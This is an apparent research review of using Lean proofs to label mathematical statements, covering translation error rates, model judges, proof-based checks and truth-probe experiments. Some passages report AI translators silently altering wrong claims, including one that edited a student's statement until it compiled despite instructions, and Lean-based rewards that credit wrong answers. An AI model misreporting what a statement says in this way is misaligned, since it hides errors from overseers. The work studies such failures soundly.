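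A labeller can fix this by changing the sentence given to the model so that it names the kind of density. Choosing the best Lean version doesn't work, because the original English sentence doesn't determine which version is right.

The same difficulty affects the system's headline result of nine solved Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom checked the nine Lean statements and found that they belong to seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved. Whether problem 741 was resolved depends on how it is read, only two of the three parts of problem 12 were settled, and the system proved only a variant of problem 138. All nine proofs are correct, but only four provide a label for a whole problem as posed.

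### Connes's rigidity conjecture

OpenAI's release of 1 August 2026 shows how hard a translation can be to judge. One of its ten results, each with a Lean proof, was a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes. One can build an algebra, called the group von Neumann algebra, from certain infinite groups. Connes conjectured that if a group has property (T), a rigidity condition, and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, then the algebra determines the group. A counterexample requires two different groups of this kind with the same algebra.

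Within a day, a critic argued that OpenAI's groups fail the condition on conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critic's argument, and other readers found an apparent error in its group theory. They also found that the critic's institution seemed to exist only as a website. The dispute was unresolved when Kallel and El Louadi finished their account on 28 August, and at least two more machine-generated counterexamples from other laboratories were circulating by then.

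Kallel and El Louadi's own evidence makes the critique's main objection look weak. They report that the formal statement explicitly contains the condition on conjugates and defines it in the standard way. The statement claims only that suitable groups exist, so any two groups that meet the condition will do. Once the kernel has accepted a proof that these two meet it, the objection could succeed only if the kernel had a bug. Kallel and El Louadi nonetheless treat the dispute as a separate kind of mistranslation, in which a condition holds "by construction rather than by content". It is hard to see what an auditor would check for in that category.

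The 22 custom definitions in the 223-line statement are a better reason for caution. They include property (T), the algebra and what it means for two algebras to be the same. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the definition of property (T) considers only spaces in the same "universe" as the group. Universes are the size levels into which Lean sorts its types. This restriction looks harmless, because a countable group that fails property (T) already fails it on a space small enough to fit in the lowest universe. But someone has to make that argument, and similar ones for the other definitions.

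Across the release, Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement files contain 218 custom definitions for 38 theorems. A result on Ramsey numbers needed only three, while one on the closest vector problem, a computational problem important in cryptography, needed 40, including its own Turing machines and its own version of the class NP. OpenAI's records give the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning an AI system did the reviewing. A labeller has good reason to prefer the Ramsey result to the Connes result, although the kernel accepted both.

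### Measured error rates

The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* had fixed 291 mistranslations by the time they described the collection, and they sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translator misstated the claim | 140 (48%) | vertex set fixed too early in Erdős 944 |
| Translator misunderstood how Lean represents something | 103 (35%) | polynomial growth at n = 0 |
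| Source relied on an unwritten convention | 23 (8%) | "for large N" in Green's problem |
| Claim changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) | "exactly" for "at most" in Erdős 918 |
| Misplaced bracket or similar slip | 9 (3%) | Erdős 1054 |
| Mathematical error in the source | 1 (0.3%) | Erdős 728 |

In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the English was accurate and explicit, and the translator made the mistake. These mistakes can be as small as a misplaced bracket. In Erdős 1054, the question is whether the ratio f(n)/n takes arbitrarily large values. The misplaced bracket made the Lean version compare each separate ratio with infinity, and since each ratio is finite, the answer was always no.

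The one mathematical error came from a faulty source that the translator followed faithfully. Erdős 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b each larger than a fixed fraction ε of n, such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, and a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. The source had left out an upper limit on a + b, so the problem has a trivial solution when ε is below 1. If a = n, both products equal n! × b!, so one divides the other, and a large b satisfies the remaining conditions. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the eventual result, which Harmonic's prover Aristotle formalized on 6 January 2026, as the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. Five of the 100 conjectures in Khaitan and colleagues' study also had badly worded sources, so this defect isn't limited to old problems.

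The collection has had 291 fixes for 7,559 statements, or 3.8%, but this counts only errors that someone noticed. The maintainers also audited a fixed random sample of 100 known results from an early release and found 14 mistranslations, which they call a lower bound. Seven slightly changed the meaning but left the problem at least as hard, four made the statement unprovable, and three weakened the claim.

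The sample is small, so the true rate for similar statements could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Half of the 100 statements were textbook facts or simple tests of definitions, which are easier to translate than research results, so the overall rate probably understates the rate for research results. If all 14 errors were among the other 50 statements, that rate would be 28%. The collection had these errors even though its statements undergo human review.

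Older benchmarks have fared worse. MiniF2F has 488 competition-level problems, and researchers have trained and tested provers on it for years. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of them. That figure overstates the share of wrong labels because it includes simplifications, such as formal versions that supply the answer contestants were supposed to find. ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, also needed corrections. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit, *Ground False*, that produced a corrected version, ProofNet-Verified.

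Qiu and colleagues' own benchmark contains 197 translations from 18 Lean projects, including those on Fermat's Last Theorem and sphere packing, and 110 of them are mistranslations. This 56% doesn't measure how common errors are, because the researchers searched the projects' histories for commits that looked like corrections. Of the translations, 138 form 69 pairs of versions from before and after a change. The benchmark is more informative about the kinds of error. Wrong conditions or domains affected 48 of the 110 mistranslations, wrong formulas or bounds 30, missing properties or conclusions 26, wrong objects 22, and quantifier errors only eight. Some had more than one error.

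FaithformBench measures whether a translator keeps false claims false, which matters more for labels. A language model altered 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematical problems to make each one wrong, and a panel of three models judged that 97.8% of the alterations succeeded. Eight translation systems then turned both versions of each step into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. The translator has introduced an error if the prover refutes the translation of a correct step, and has silently corrected an error if the prover proves the translation of a wrong one.

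Four of the systems were small models trained specifically for translation, and all four silently corrected many wrong steps. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, was also the most prone to silent correction. This is probably because training rewarded provable Lean, and the easiest way to make a false claim provable is to change it. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected steps significantly less often. Silent correction is especially harmful for labelling because it causes false sentences to be labelled "true". False sentences that people tend to believe are the kind that distinguish truth from popular belief, and a translator may well "correct" them.

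The method can show that a translation is wrong but can't show that it is right. According to the benchmark paper, a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

### Can a machine certify the translation?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can, even in principle. They adapt an argument that James Fetzer made in 1988 about computer programs, which is that a proof can relate one formal object to another but can't show that a formal object matches something outside the formal system. For mathematical statements the argument goes like this:

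1. Let Q be the informal question and S the formal statement. To prove that S means the same as Q, a program needs both in a formal language.
2. Someone therefore has to write a formal version of Q, called S′.
3. The program can now try to prove that S and S′ are equivalent. But whether S′ means the same as Q is the original question again.
4. Adding a third version only repeats the problem. At some point, a person has to read a formal statement and judge that it means Q.

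The argument is sound for *proofs* of faithfulness, since no kernel can certify that a Lean statement captures an English sentence. But step 1 assumes that the check must be a proof, and most checks that people rely on are not. A language model can check whether the English and the Lean match without a formal version of the English. It will sometimes be wrong, but a researcher can estimate how often by comparing its verdicts with careful human ones on a sample.

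Labels for choosing between probes only need to be mostly right, so a small share of errors is acceptable. On Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged 81% of the mistranslations and about 14% of the faithful translations. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 statements, of which 140 are mistranslations, as in the audit of *Formal Conjectures*. At those rates, the model would let through about 27 of the mistranslations and 740 of the 860 faithful translations. If the researcher discards everything it flags, about 27 of the remaining 767 statements would be wrong, or 3.5% instead of 14%.

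That estimate is probably optimistic. GPT-6 Astra supplied the first verdicts for the benchmark, and a person decided only the uncertain cases. The 81% therefore partly measures agreement between two OpenAI models, and any misreading they share would count as a success. Also, somebody had already noticed and corrected most of the benchmark's errors, while a researcher needs to catch errors that nobody has noticed.

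Proofs can still expose some mistranslations. When a prover refutes a statement that mathematicians know to be true, or proves a famous open problem in a few lines, the translation is almost certainly wrong. *Formal Conjectures* reports that most of the proofs and disproofs its provers find reveal mistranslations. Step 3 can also help. If two people translate a sentence independently and the kernel accepts a proof that their versions are equivalent, any remaining error is one they both made.

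Two parts of the argument hold. A human judge is still needed, if only to measure how reliable the automatic checks are, and no check can find a single meaning for an ambiguous sentence, such as the one in problem 741. Trying to formalize such a sentence often changes it. For example, several attempts to translate Erdős 978 led the website to add conditions to the English version.

Kallel and El Louadi also conclude that formal proofs will accumulate faster than experts can check what they mean. Few people know enough about both von Neumann algebras and Lean to judge the Connes statement. In May, by contrast, five mathematicians published a readable, checked version of OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture on the day OpenAI announced it.

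This shortage matters less for labelling than for mathematics as a whole, because a researcher who wants labels can choose statements that are easy to check. Anyone who has learned some Lean can check that `∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)` means that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. The statement uses only Mathlib definitions, which thousands of people have read, so there are no new definitions to check.

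## What do translation errors do to the labels, and how can they be caught?

A mistranslated statement can produce a wrong label only if a prover proves or disproves it. The share of wrong labels, or label noise, therefore depends on both how many statements are mistranslated and how often provers prove or disprove them.

The share of wrong labels can be higher than the share of wrong translations, because a prover may settle mistranslated statements more often than faithful ones. In a hypothetical case, a researcher translates 1,000 conjectures into Lean and gets 100 wrong. A prover settles 10% of the 900 faithful translations, giving 90 labels, and 60% of the 100 mistranslations, giving 60 more. So 60 of the 150 labels, or 40%, are for Lean statements that don't mean the same thing as the English. Some of these labels will still be right, because a mistranslation can have the same truth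 value as the original. If half of them are, 30 of the 150 labels are wrong, an error rate of 20% compared with 10% for the translations.

In general, if m is the share of mistranslations in the collection, and a prover settles them r times as often as faithful translations, their share of the labels is

mr / (mr + 1 − m).

In the example, m is 0.1 and r is 6, which gives 0.6/1.5 = 40%. If r were 1, the share would stay at 10%. The ratio r tends to be largest for hard collections, where provers seldom settle a faithful statement, so the problem is worst for open conjectures. If the prover settled only 2% of the faithful translations, there would be 18 sound labels and the same 60 from mistranslations, so 77% of the labels would belong to the wrong statement.

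### Are mistranslated statements easier to settle?

The most direct comparison comes from Khaitan and colleagues. The model settled two of their five conjectures with faulty wording (40%) and nine of the 87 sound ones (10%). That would make r about 4, but the evidence is thin, because a gap at least this large would arise about 11% of the time even if the wording made no difference. Three of the faulty conjectures had no clear true-or-false reading, so nobody could have settled them. On the other hand, a fault is easier to notice once a model has exploited it, so some of the 78 unresolved conjectures may have faults that nobody has found.

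A high ratio would also explain why most of what provers settle in *Formal Conjectures* turns out to be mistranslated.

Errors are also common among the proved statements for easier problems. Tao and Xu (2026), in *TheoremForge*, ran 2,000 competition-style problems through a translation model and a proving model, which together proved 251 statements. A panel of other models judged only 172 of these faithful, so by its judgment 31% of the proofs were for the wrong statement. A longer pipeline, which checked each translation's meaning before trying to prove it, proved 289 statements, of which 13% failed the panel's check. These figures don't determine r, which also depends on the error rate among the unproved translations.

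Results in *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) point the other way. The paper translated models' answers to school competition problems into Lean and compared the prover's verdicts with the answer key. With one proof attempt per answer, the prover confirmed about 30% of the right answers, and with 16 attempts it confirmed nearly 90%. In both cases, about 85% of the confirmed answers were right. If the wrong answers that got through had been much easier to prove than the right ones, they would have made up a larger share of the confirmed answers after one attempt than after 16. So r is probably well above 1 for open conjectures and close to 1 for problems that a prover can nearly always solve.

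### Which way the errors lean

Whether a mistranslation pushes a label towards "true" or "false" depends on the form of the claim:

| Translator's mistake | "Every object has the property" | "Some object has the property" |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a condition | a true claim can become false | a false claim can become true |
| Adds a condition | a false claim can become true | a true claim can become false |
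| Writes conditions that contradict each other | always provable | always refutable |

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a textbook, which states that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook's author assumes that every matrix in the set is invertible, but the Lean version omitted this assumption. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. A prover could therefore refute the Lean version, and the true theorem would get the label "false".

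In another of their examples, the translator made a condition too weak to matter. In the original theorem, an analytic function g has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and g sends every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version of the second condition never mentioned the original loop, so it always held. That left the claim that every analytic function that is never zero has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without the origin.

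Silent corrections, which *FaithformBench* measured, push labels towards "true". *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check students' prose proofs. Experts found that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. Lean rejects such a product, so the system kept editing the statement until it compiled, which removed the student's mistake despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

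The same kind of repair can happen inside a proof. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a prose proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1 wrongly places the polynomial's double root at −1 instead of 1. A chatbot asked to translate the proof returned a correct Lean proof instead. The theorem's label "true" is right, but labeling the prose steps from the Lean file would mark a false step true.

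One-sided errors like these do more damage than random ones. Suppose a researcher has 200 labelled sentences, 20 of which are true but leave a condition unstated. The translator takes all 20 literally and the prover refutes them, so they are labelled false. Probe A tracks truth perfectly. Probe B gives the same answers, except that it classifies any sentence with an unstated condition as false. B matches all 200 labels and A matches only 180, so the researcher picks B.

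If the 20 wrong labels instead fall at random, about two land on the 20 terse sentences and 18 on the rest. A still scores 90%. B disagrees with the labels on the same 18 ordinary sentences and on about 18 terse ones, so it scores 82%, and the researcher picks A. Random errors lower both scores without favouring a wrong candidate, whereas one-sided errors favour any candidate that detects the wording that caused them. Collecting more labels with the same one-sided errors only makes the wrong choice look better supported.

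### Model judges

The cheapest way to catch translation errors is to have a language model compare the Lean with the English. Zhang and colleagues accept a translation if it compiles and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both grade it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. They tested this rule on 59 textbook statements translated by Harmonic's prover, Aristotle. The rule accepted 46 translations, and a majority of three human reviewers confirmed 44 of these, or 96%.

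That figure depends on the sample, in which nearly 90% of the translations that compiled were faithful. Only six that compiled were unfaithful, and the rule accepted two of them. The figure would be much worse for a labelled set with many more mistranslations.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed judge. It scores how well the Lean translation preserves the premises (P), the conclusion (C) and the overall meaning (H), and combines the scores as √(P × C) × H. A translation that scores 1 on premises but 0.25 on the conclusion can therefore score at most 0.5 overall. Two experts checked 135 of the judge's verdicts. It had accepted 105 of the 115 translations they considered faithful, but also 13 of the 20 they considered unfaithful.

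The next table shows the effect of such rates on the invented set of 150 labels, 60 of which come from mistranslations. The calculation assumes that half of the mistranslated statements that pass a filter have the right label by chance.

| Filter | Mistranslations accepted | Faithful translations accepted | Labels left | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | all | 150 | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues' judge | 13 of 20 | 105 of 115 | 121 | 16% |
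| Zhang and colleagues' two judges | 2 of 6 | 44 of 47 | 104 | 10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, short prompt (Qiu and colleagues) | 21 of 110 | 74 of 86 | 89 | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, longer prompt (Qiu and colleagues) | 8 of 109 | 46 of 85 | 53 | 4% |

The rates come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the judges. The longer prompt, which requires a structured comparison, is stricter. It catches more errors but also discards almost half of the faithful translations.

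The real noise could be higher than the table shows. Of the 13 unfaithful translations that Wang and colleagues' judge accepted, six were vacuous or trivial, five added or strengthened assumptions, and five weakened conclusions, with some overlap. These errors usually make a claim easier to prove, so the errors the judge misses are the ones most likely to get a label from the prover.

Adding a second judge provides only limited extra assurance. Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted (98.7%), but Zhang and colleagues don't treat this agreement as independent confirmation because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

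A judge can also be less capable than the translator. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed them and found only four real errors. The review wasn't neutral, since Opus was checking some of its own work. However, Lean provided evidence that GPT-5.2 misgraded translations without relying on the review, by proving the two versions equivalent in nine pairs that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

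Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula. If a share e of the translations is wrong, and the judge accepts a share a of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the faithful ones, then the share of its rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − a) / (e(1 − a) + (1 − e)f).

With a and f both at 10%, this is 79% when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are.

The formula also gives a reason to run the judge after the proof search. In the invented example, 10% of all translations are wrong, but 40% of the labelled ones are. With the same error rates, half of the judge's rejections would be real translation errors if it ran before the search, and 86% if it ran after. Running it after the search would also leave only 150 statements to check instead of 1,000.

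The number of steps a translation takes is another warning sign that is easy to record. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203 out of 227. The number that passed both judges rose from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled and did not pass both rose from 9 to 76. With error messages available, 83% of the translations that took one or two steps passed, compared with 12% of those that took 19 to 24.

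### Back-translation

Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement into literal English, with instructions to preserve any oddity rather than correct it, and another compare this English with the original. In early drafts, they used this check to find that one statement had left out a change of scale and another had lost part of its conclusion. They fixed both, and all 13 final versions passed.

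Those 13 include the two conjectures whose English wording was faulty. Back-translation could not flag them, because the Lean matched the faulty English. It can also miss errors caused by Lean's conventions. A literal translation of `∀ a b : ℕ, a - b + b = a` is "for all natural numbers a and b, a − b + b = a", which looks like the identity taught in school. Back-translation can help here only if it mentions that Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero.

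### Checks that use proofs

A prover can check whether two independent translations are equivalent. For the first running example, one translator might write "even" and another "divisible by 2":

```lean
example : (∀ n : ℕ, Even (n ^ 2 + n)) ↔ (∀ n : ℕ, 2 ∣ n ^ 2 + n) :=
  ⟨fun h n => even_iff_two_dvd.mp (h n),
   fun h n => even_iff_two_dvd.mpr (h n)⟩
```

A proof that two translations are equivalent isn't enough to show that they mean the same thing, because any two true statements imply each other. For example, Lean can prove that "n² + n is always even" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4". A method called BEq therefore requires a proof of each statement that uses the other, and it limits the prover's effort. Zhang and colleagues applied a version of it to 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted, with one of each pair confirmed by an expert. It certified 113 pairs (62%), including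 all 46 written in essentially the same way but only 67 of the 137 written differently. The search found no qualifying proof for the other 70, which doesn't show that the versions differ.

Another check looks for contradictory hypotheses. The false claim that 3^(x+2) = 51 when 3^x = 5 became provable because a translator had made x a natural number. A prover given only the hypothesis can expose this by proving `¬ ∃ x : ℕ, 3 ^ x = 5`. This check would miss the statistics theorem whose conditions forced every increment to be zero, because sums of zeros satisfy those conditions. It would also miss the loop condition, which was always true rather than contradictory.

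A prover can also expose a bad translation of a known theorem by proving the negation of the translated statement. This test doesn't work directly on open conjectures, where a disproof could be a genuine discovery, but a researcher can mix known theorems into the batch to estimate how often the same translator turns a true claim into a false one. The estimate will be too low because the prover won't disprove every bad translation. In the audited sample from *Formal Conjectures*, four of the 100 known results were unprovable as stated, but Google DeepMind's AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 in ten runs at each of two search budgets. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* found 16 unprovable statements in miniF2F, which suggests that such errors can survive for a long time.

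One way to check a definition is to prove simple facts that should hold if it is right. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 such test statements, with proofs for 98% of them. A test that the grid of integer pairs has polynomial growth would have exposed the faulty definition that required a bound at n = 0. These tests catch only errors that appear in the cases someone thinks to include.

Sometimes the proof shows that a translation error doesn't matter. The Lean version of Erdős problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof never used it. The same proof works without the hypothesis, so the label is right for the intended statement.

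### Experts, and errors that every translator makes

Researchers measure the other filters against expert judgment, but experts disagree too. On Zhang and colleagues' sample of 59, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. The three reviewers scored the matrix translation above, which is false as written, 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and Gemini gave it 10. In two other cases, most of the reviewers accepted a translation that Lean checks later showed to be wrong. One of these translations had dropped the condition a ≤ b, without which the claim is false.

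The hardest errors to catch are those that every translator makes. Ben Green's question about sums of two sets doesn't mention that N should be large, so two translators would probably both write a claim about every N ≥ 1, and their versions would be equivalent. A back-translation matches the original sentence, and a model judge doesn't flag the omission. Only a reader who knows the subject, or a suspiciously easy disproof, is likely to reveal the error, so experts with limited time should start with the statements that were easiest to prove or disprove.

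### Giving the model the formal statement

Giving the model the Lean statement itself avoids translation noise, because the kernel's verdict applies directly to that text.

For research mathematics, the text can be long because the model also needs the definitions. Half of the statements in Qiu and colleagues' benchmark depend on ten or more definitions and other declarations from the same project, and a few depend on hundreds.

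The bigger limitation is that a probe can work on Lean and fail on prose. It may detect features of formal text that have no counterpart in English. Lean's conventions can also give a formula a different meaning from the one it appears to have. A probe that tracks school algebra would label `∀ a b : ℕ, a - b + b = a` true, but it is false in Lean, where subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0.

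Formal labels are still useful as a control. Suppose, in another invented example, that a probe is right on 95% of the Lean statements and a researcher estimates that 20% of the labels on the English versions are wrong. If the label errors are random and the probe works equally well on English, it should agree with about 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the English labels. Measured agreement of 75% would be no cause for concern, but 60% would suggest that the probe doesn't carry over to English or that more of the labels are wrong than estimated.

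### Systems that act on Lean's verdicts

Some AI systems already use Lean's verdicts on translated claims, and their results show how reliable those verdicts are without filtering. Wang and colleagues' system finds the first wrong step in a prose proof by breaking the proof into small claims, translating the suspicious ones into Lean, and trying to prove or refute those that pass the judge. If a claim fails the judge or the proof search runs out of time, the system records "inconclusive" and doesn't count this as evidence that the step is wrong.

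On 350 olympiad problems, the system with GPT-5.4 named the right step, or correctly reported that there was no error, 81.4% of the time. A version that kept the small claims but not Lean scored 73.4%. A version with Lean but a looser judge of translations scored 70.9%, so verdicts on badly translated claims were no better than no verdicts. The system tries to prove claims that look right and refute those that look wrong. A labeller shouldn't copy this, because it lets a model's prior opinion decide which verdict a claim can get.

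Chen and colleagues use Lean's proof checks to train a model without an answer key. For each question, the model writes eight solutions. The question and the most common answer go to a translator, then to a model that checks the translation, and then to a prover. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

On the training questions, 84.5% of the answers that Lean confirmed were right, compared with 75.9% of those that a language model approved. The other 15.5% of the confirmed answers were wrong but labeled "true". Translation failures can therefore lead to false rewards, although Chen and colleagues call them conservative because they lead to no verdict. Their description is true of translations that don't compile. Many of the wrong labels are explained by the step that checks whether translations are faithful. Its published accuracy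 figures imply that it accepted roughly half of the unfaithful translations on two of three test sets, and about a fifth on the third.

The system never tries to prove that an answer is wrong, so a question gets no verdict whenever the proof search fails. In one training run, 47% of the questions had no verdict at the start and 29% at the end. For these questions, Chen and colleagues use a rule called ResZero, which slightly penalises the most common answer and moves reward towards the more common of the other answers. Suppose four solutions give answer A, three give B and one gives C. With a penalty constant of 0.1, each A gets −0.025, each B gets about 0.108 and the C gets −0.225, so the eight rewards add up to zero.

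This is a mild form of counting unproved answers as false, and the bonus often goes to another wrong answer. About 80% of the groups whose most common answer was wrong contained no right answer. A model in training can recover from such mistakes over later rounds, but a researcher who uses the labels once to choose a probe can't.

The evidence for ResZero is weaker than it looks. Averaged over three models on a set of benchmarks, it scored 1.3 points higher than giving no reward and 6.1 points higher than rewarding the most common answer whenever Lean gave no verdict. But by the paper's formula, that last rule rewards the most common answer whether or not Lean confirms it, so it is identical to majority voting, which the researchers also tested. The two should have scored about the same, but for one model they differed by seven points. If two runs of the same rule can differ that much, a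 1.3-point advantage could be chance. Giving no reward, the counterpart of leaving a statement unlabelled, may be just as good.

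## Do probes read the truth of mathematical statements at all?

We found no published experiment that labels statements with a proof assistant and then tests truth probes on them. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) adjusts a language model's activations to improve its proofs, not to separate true statements from false ones. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on arithmetic, logic puzzles, school word problems and simple facts. In these experiments, a linear probe can often read whether a statement is true if the model can work it out in about one step. The signal weakens when the statement takes more steps to work out or its wording is less familiar.

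### Arithmetic

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on equations with one, two or three operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52. They labelled the equations by calculation, and Lean's `norm_num` tactic could certify each label, so this is close to a test with proof-checked labels. The false equations are off by 1 to 10. For comparison, they used statements about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They fitted a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the work on three other models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

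The metric is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and ranking every false statement above every true one gives 0.

Probes for simple city facts were almost perfect from layer 4, but at layer 12 a probe for one-operation equations still scored only about 0.65. By layer 25 the one-operation probe worked well on new one-operation equations, but it did worse on equations with two operations and worse again on those with three. Training on harder equations didn't fix this, since a probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. When the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained and tested on three-operation equations scored only 0.59.

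Those low scores may not reflect any calculation. Half of the false equations are off by an odd number, so for sums, differences and products, checking whether the result should be odd or even would catch them. A feature that did only this would flag half of the false equations and none of the true ones, giving an AUROC of 0.75.

Poulis and colleagues report the result that most favours proof-derived labels. Their probe trained on one-operation equations averaged 0.96 on the city statements, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. So a direction found with mathematical labels can also separate true from false statements about geography, at least in this model. In the Gemma models, the instruction to judge correctness mainly helped probes trained on a city-counting task.

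The counting task helps to distinguish a model that lacks the facts from one that has them but doesn't compute the answer. It uses statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Probes read single cities almost perfectly, so the model has the facts, but a probe trained on lists of five cities scored only 0.82. The drop appeared as soon as the list reached three cities. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so length could explain part of the drop.

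Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the activations lies along the truth direction. At layer 25 it was 17% for simple city facts, 1% for one-operation equations and 0.5% for three-operation equations. This is discouraging for methods that find probes without labels, because they rely on truth accounting for much of the variation. The comparison is rough, though, because those methods use the difference between the activations for two answers to the same question, where truth may account for a larger share.

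The prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. For simple city facts, the direction the researchers found without an instruction was almost at right angles to the one they found when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Differently worded instructions gave directions that were close to each other. A researcher who uses proof-derived labels to choose a probe should therefore put the labelled statements in the same kind of prompt that the probe will be used on.

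### Provability in logic puzzles

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) took their labels from a logic solver. They trained small models from scratch on puzzles that consist of facts, rules and a query. For example, if the facts are A and B, and the rules are "A and B give C" and "C gives D", then the query D has a two-step proof. The solver applies the rules until nothing new follows, so it always reaches a verdict, whereas a proof search in Lean may never reach one.

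The verdicts are "provable" and "not provable", not "true" and "false". If no rule in the example leads to E, then E is not provable, but neither is its negation. The experiment therefore tests whether activations encode whether a statement is provable from the given rules, which is closer to the hypothetical feature "a prover could prove this" than to truth.

Vompa and Tammet used a probe that needed no training. At every token, they rotated each layer's activations to line up with the model's output and read the verdict from there. They compared these readings with the solver's verdicts on both the intermediate symbols and the query. Models with more layers matched the solver better, which suggests that they work through the intermediate steps.

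The number of layers a verdict takes depends on the rules. Where each rule has one condition, the model can merge rules, turning "A gives B" and "B gives C" into "A gives C", which halves the remaining chain at each layer. Verdicts on chains of length δ became readable after about log₂ δ layers, or three layers for a chain of six. Where each rule has three conditions, merging quickly becomes unmanageable, and a chain of six took about six layers. On problems five steps deep, accuracy with one-condition rules was 98% for models with eight layers and 84% for models with two, while accuracy with three-condition rules was 90% and 60%.

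These models were trained only on such puzzles and had to output the same verdict that the probe reads, so finding it in their activations is much less surprising than finding it in a model trained to predict ordinary text. The experiment is more useful as a warning about cues. In the original puzzles, the number of times the query's symbol appeared had a correlation of 0.43 with the label. Vompa and Tammet cut this to 0.08 by adding near-copies of the puzzles with the opposite label. Changing 39 to 40 in the claim about n² + n + 41 serves the same purpose for proof-derived labels.

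### School mathematics without labels

Both of those experiments either trained the probe on labels or trained the model on the task itself. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels for the task. It used school word problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution written by a model. The methods included contrast-consistent search, the main-axis method and an "easy-to-hard" probe, which learns from labelled comparisons of numbers and then judges the word problems. Most tests used Llama 3.1 8B, which had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

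In one test, the prompt mentioned that a professor thought the answer was a certain number, taken at random from one of the two solutions. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion is the most prominent of these features to the model, so the methods are more likely to find it. Farquhar's experiments with the film expert Alice had the same outcome, but these questions were mathematical, so an opinion has no bearing on the answer. The easy-to-hard probe was also affected, although its training data never mentioned a professor.

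Methods can be distracted even when the prompt doesn't introduce the distraction. The researchers took a set of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts and asked which were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning, left-wing or right-wing, better than the verdicts.

Another test varied the share of correct solutions in the training set. Contrast-consistent search subtracts the average activation of all texts that end in the same answer. When every claim is correct, this removes the effect of truth along with the effect of the wording. Suppose truth shifts the activation by +t in some direction and falsehood shifts it by −t. If a share p of the claims is correct, the texts that call the claim true have an average shift of (2p − 1)t. Subtracting this average leaves 2(1 − p)t on the correct claims and −2pt on the incorrect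 ones, with a variance of 4p(1 − p)t². The variance is t² for a balanced set, 0.36t² when 90% of the claims are correct, 0.04t² at 99% and zero at 100%.

Contrast-consistent search and the main-axis method got much worse when every training claim was correct. By the same calculation, they should also fail when every training claim is incorrect, but in that case they did at least as well as with a balanced set. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, and the simple account above can't explain it.

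A library of published theorems would produce the case that failed, because published theorems are true. A researcher can balance the set without any labels by adding the negation of every statement, since exactly one of each pair is true. However, probes often mishandle negations.

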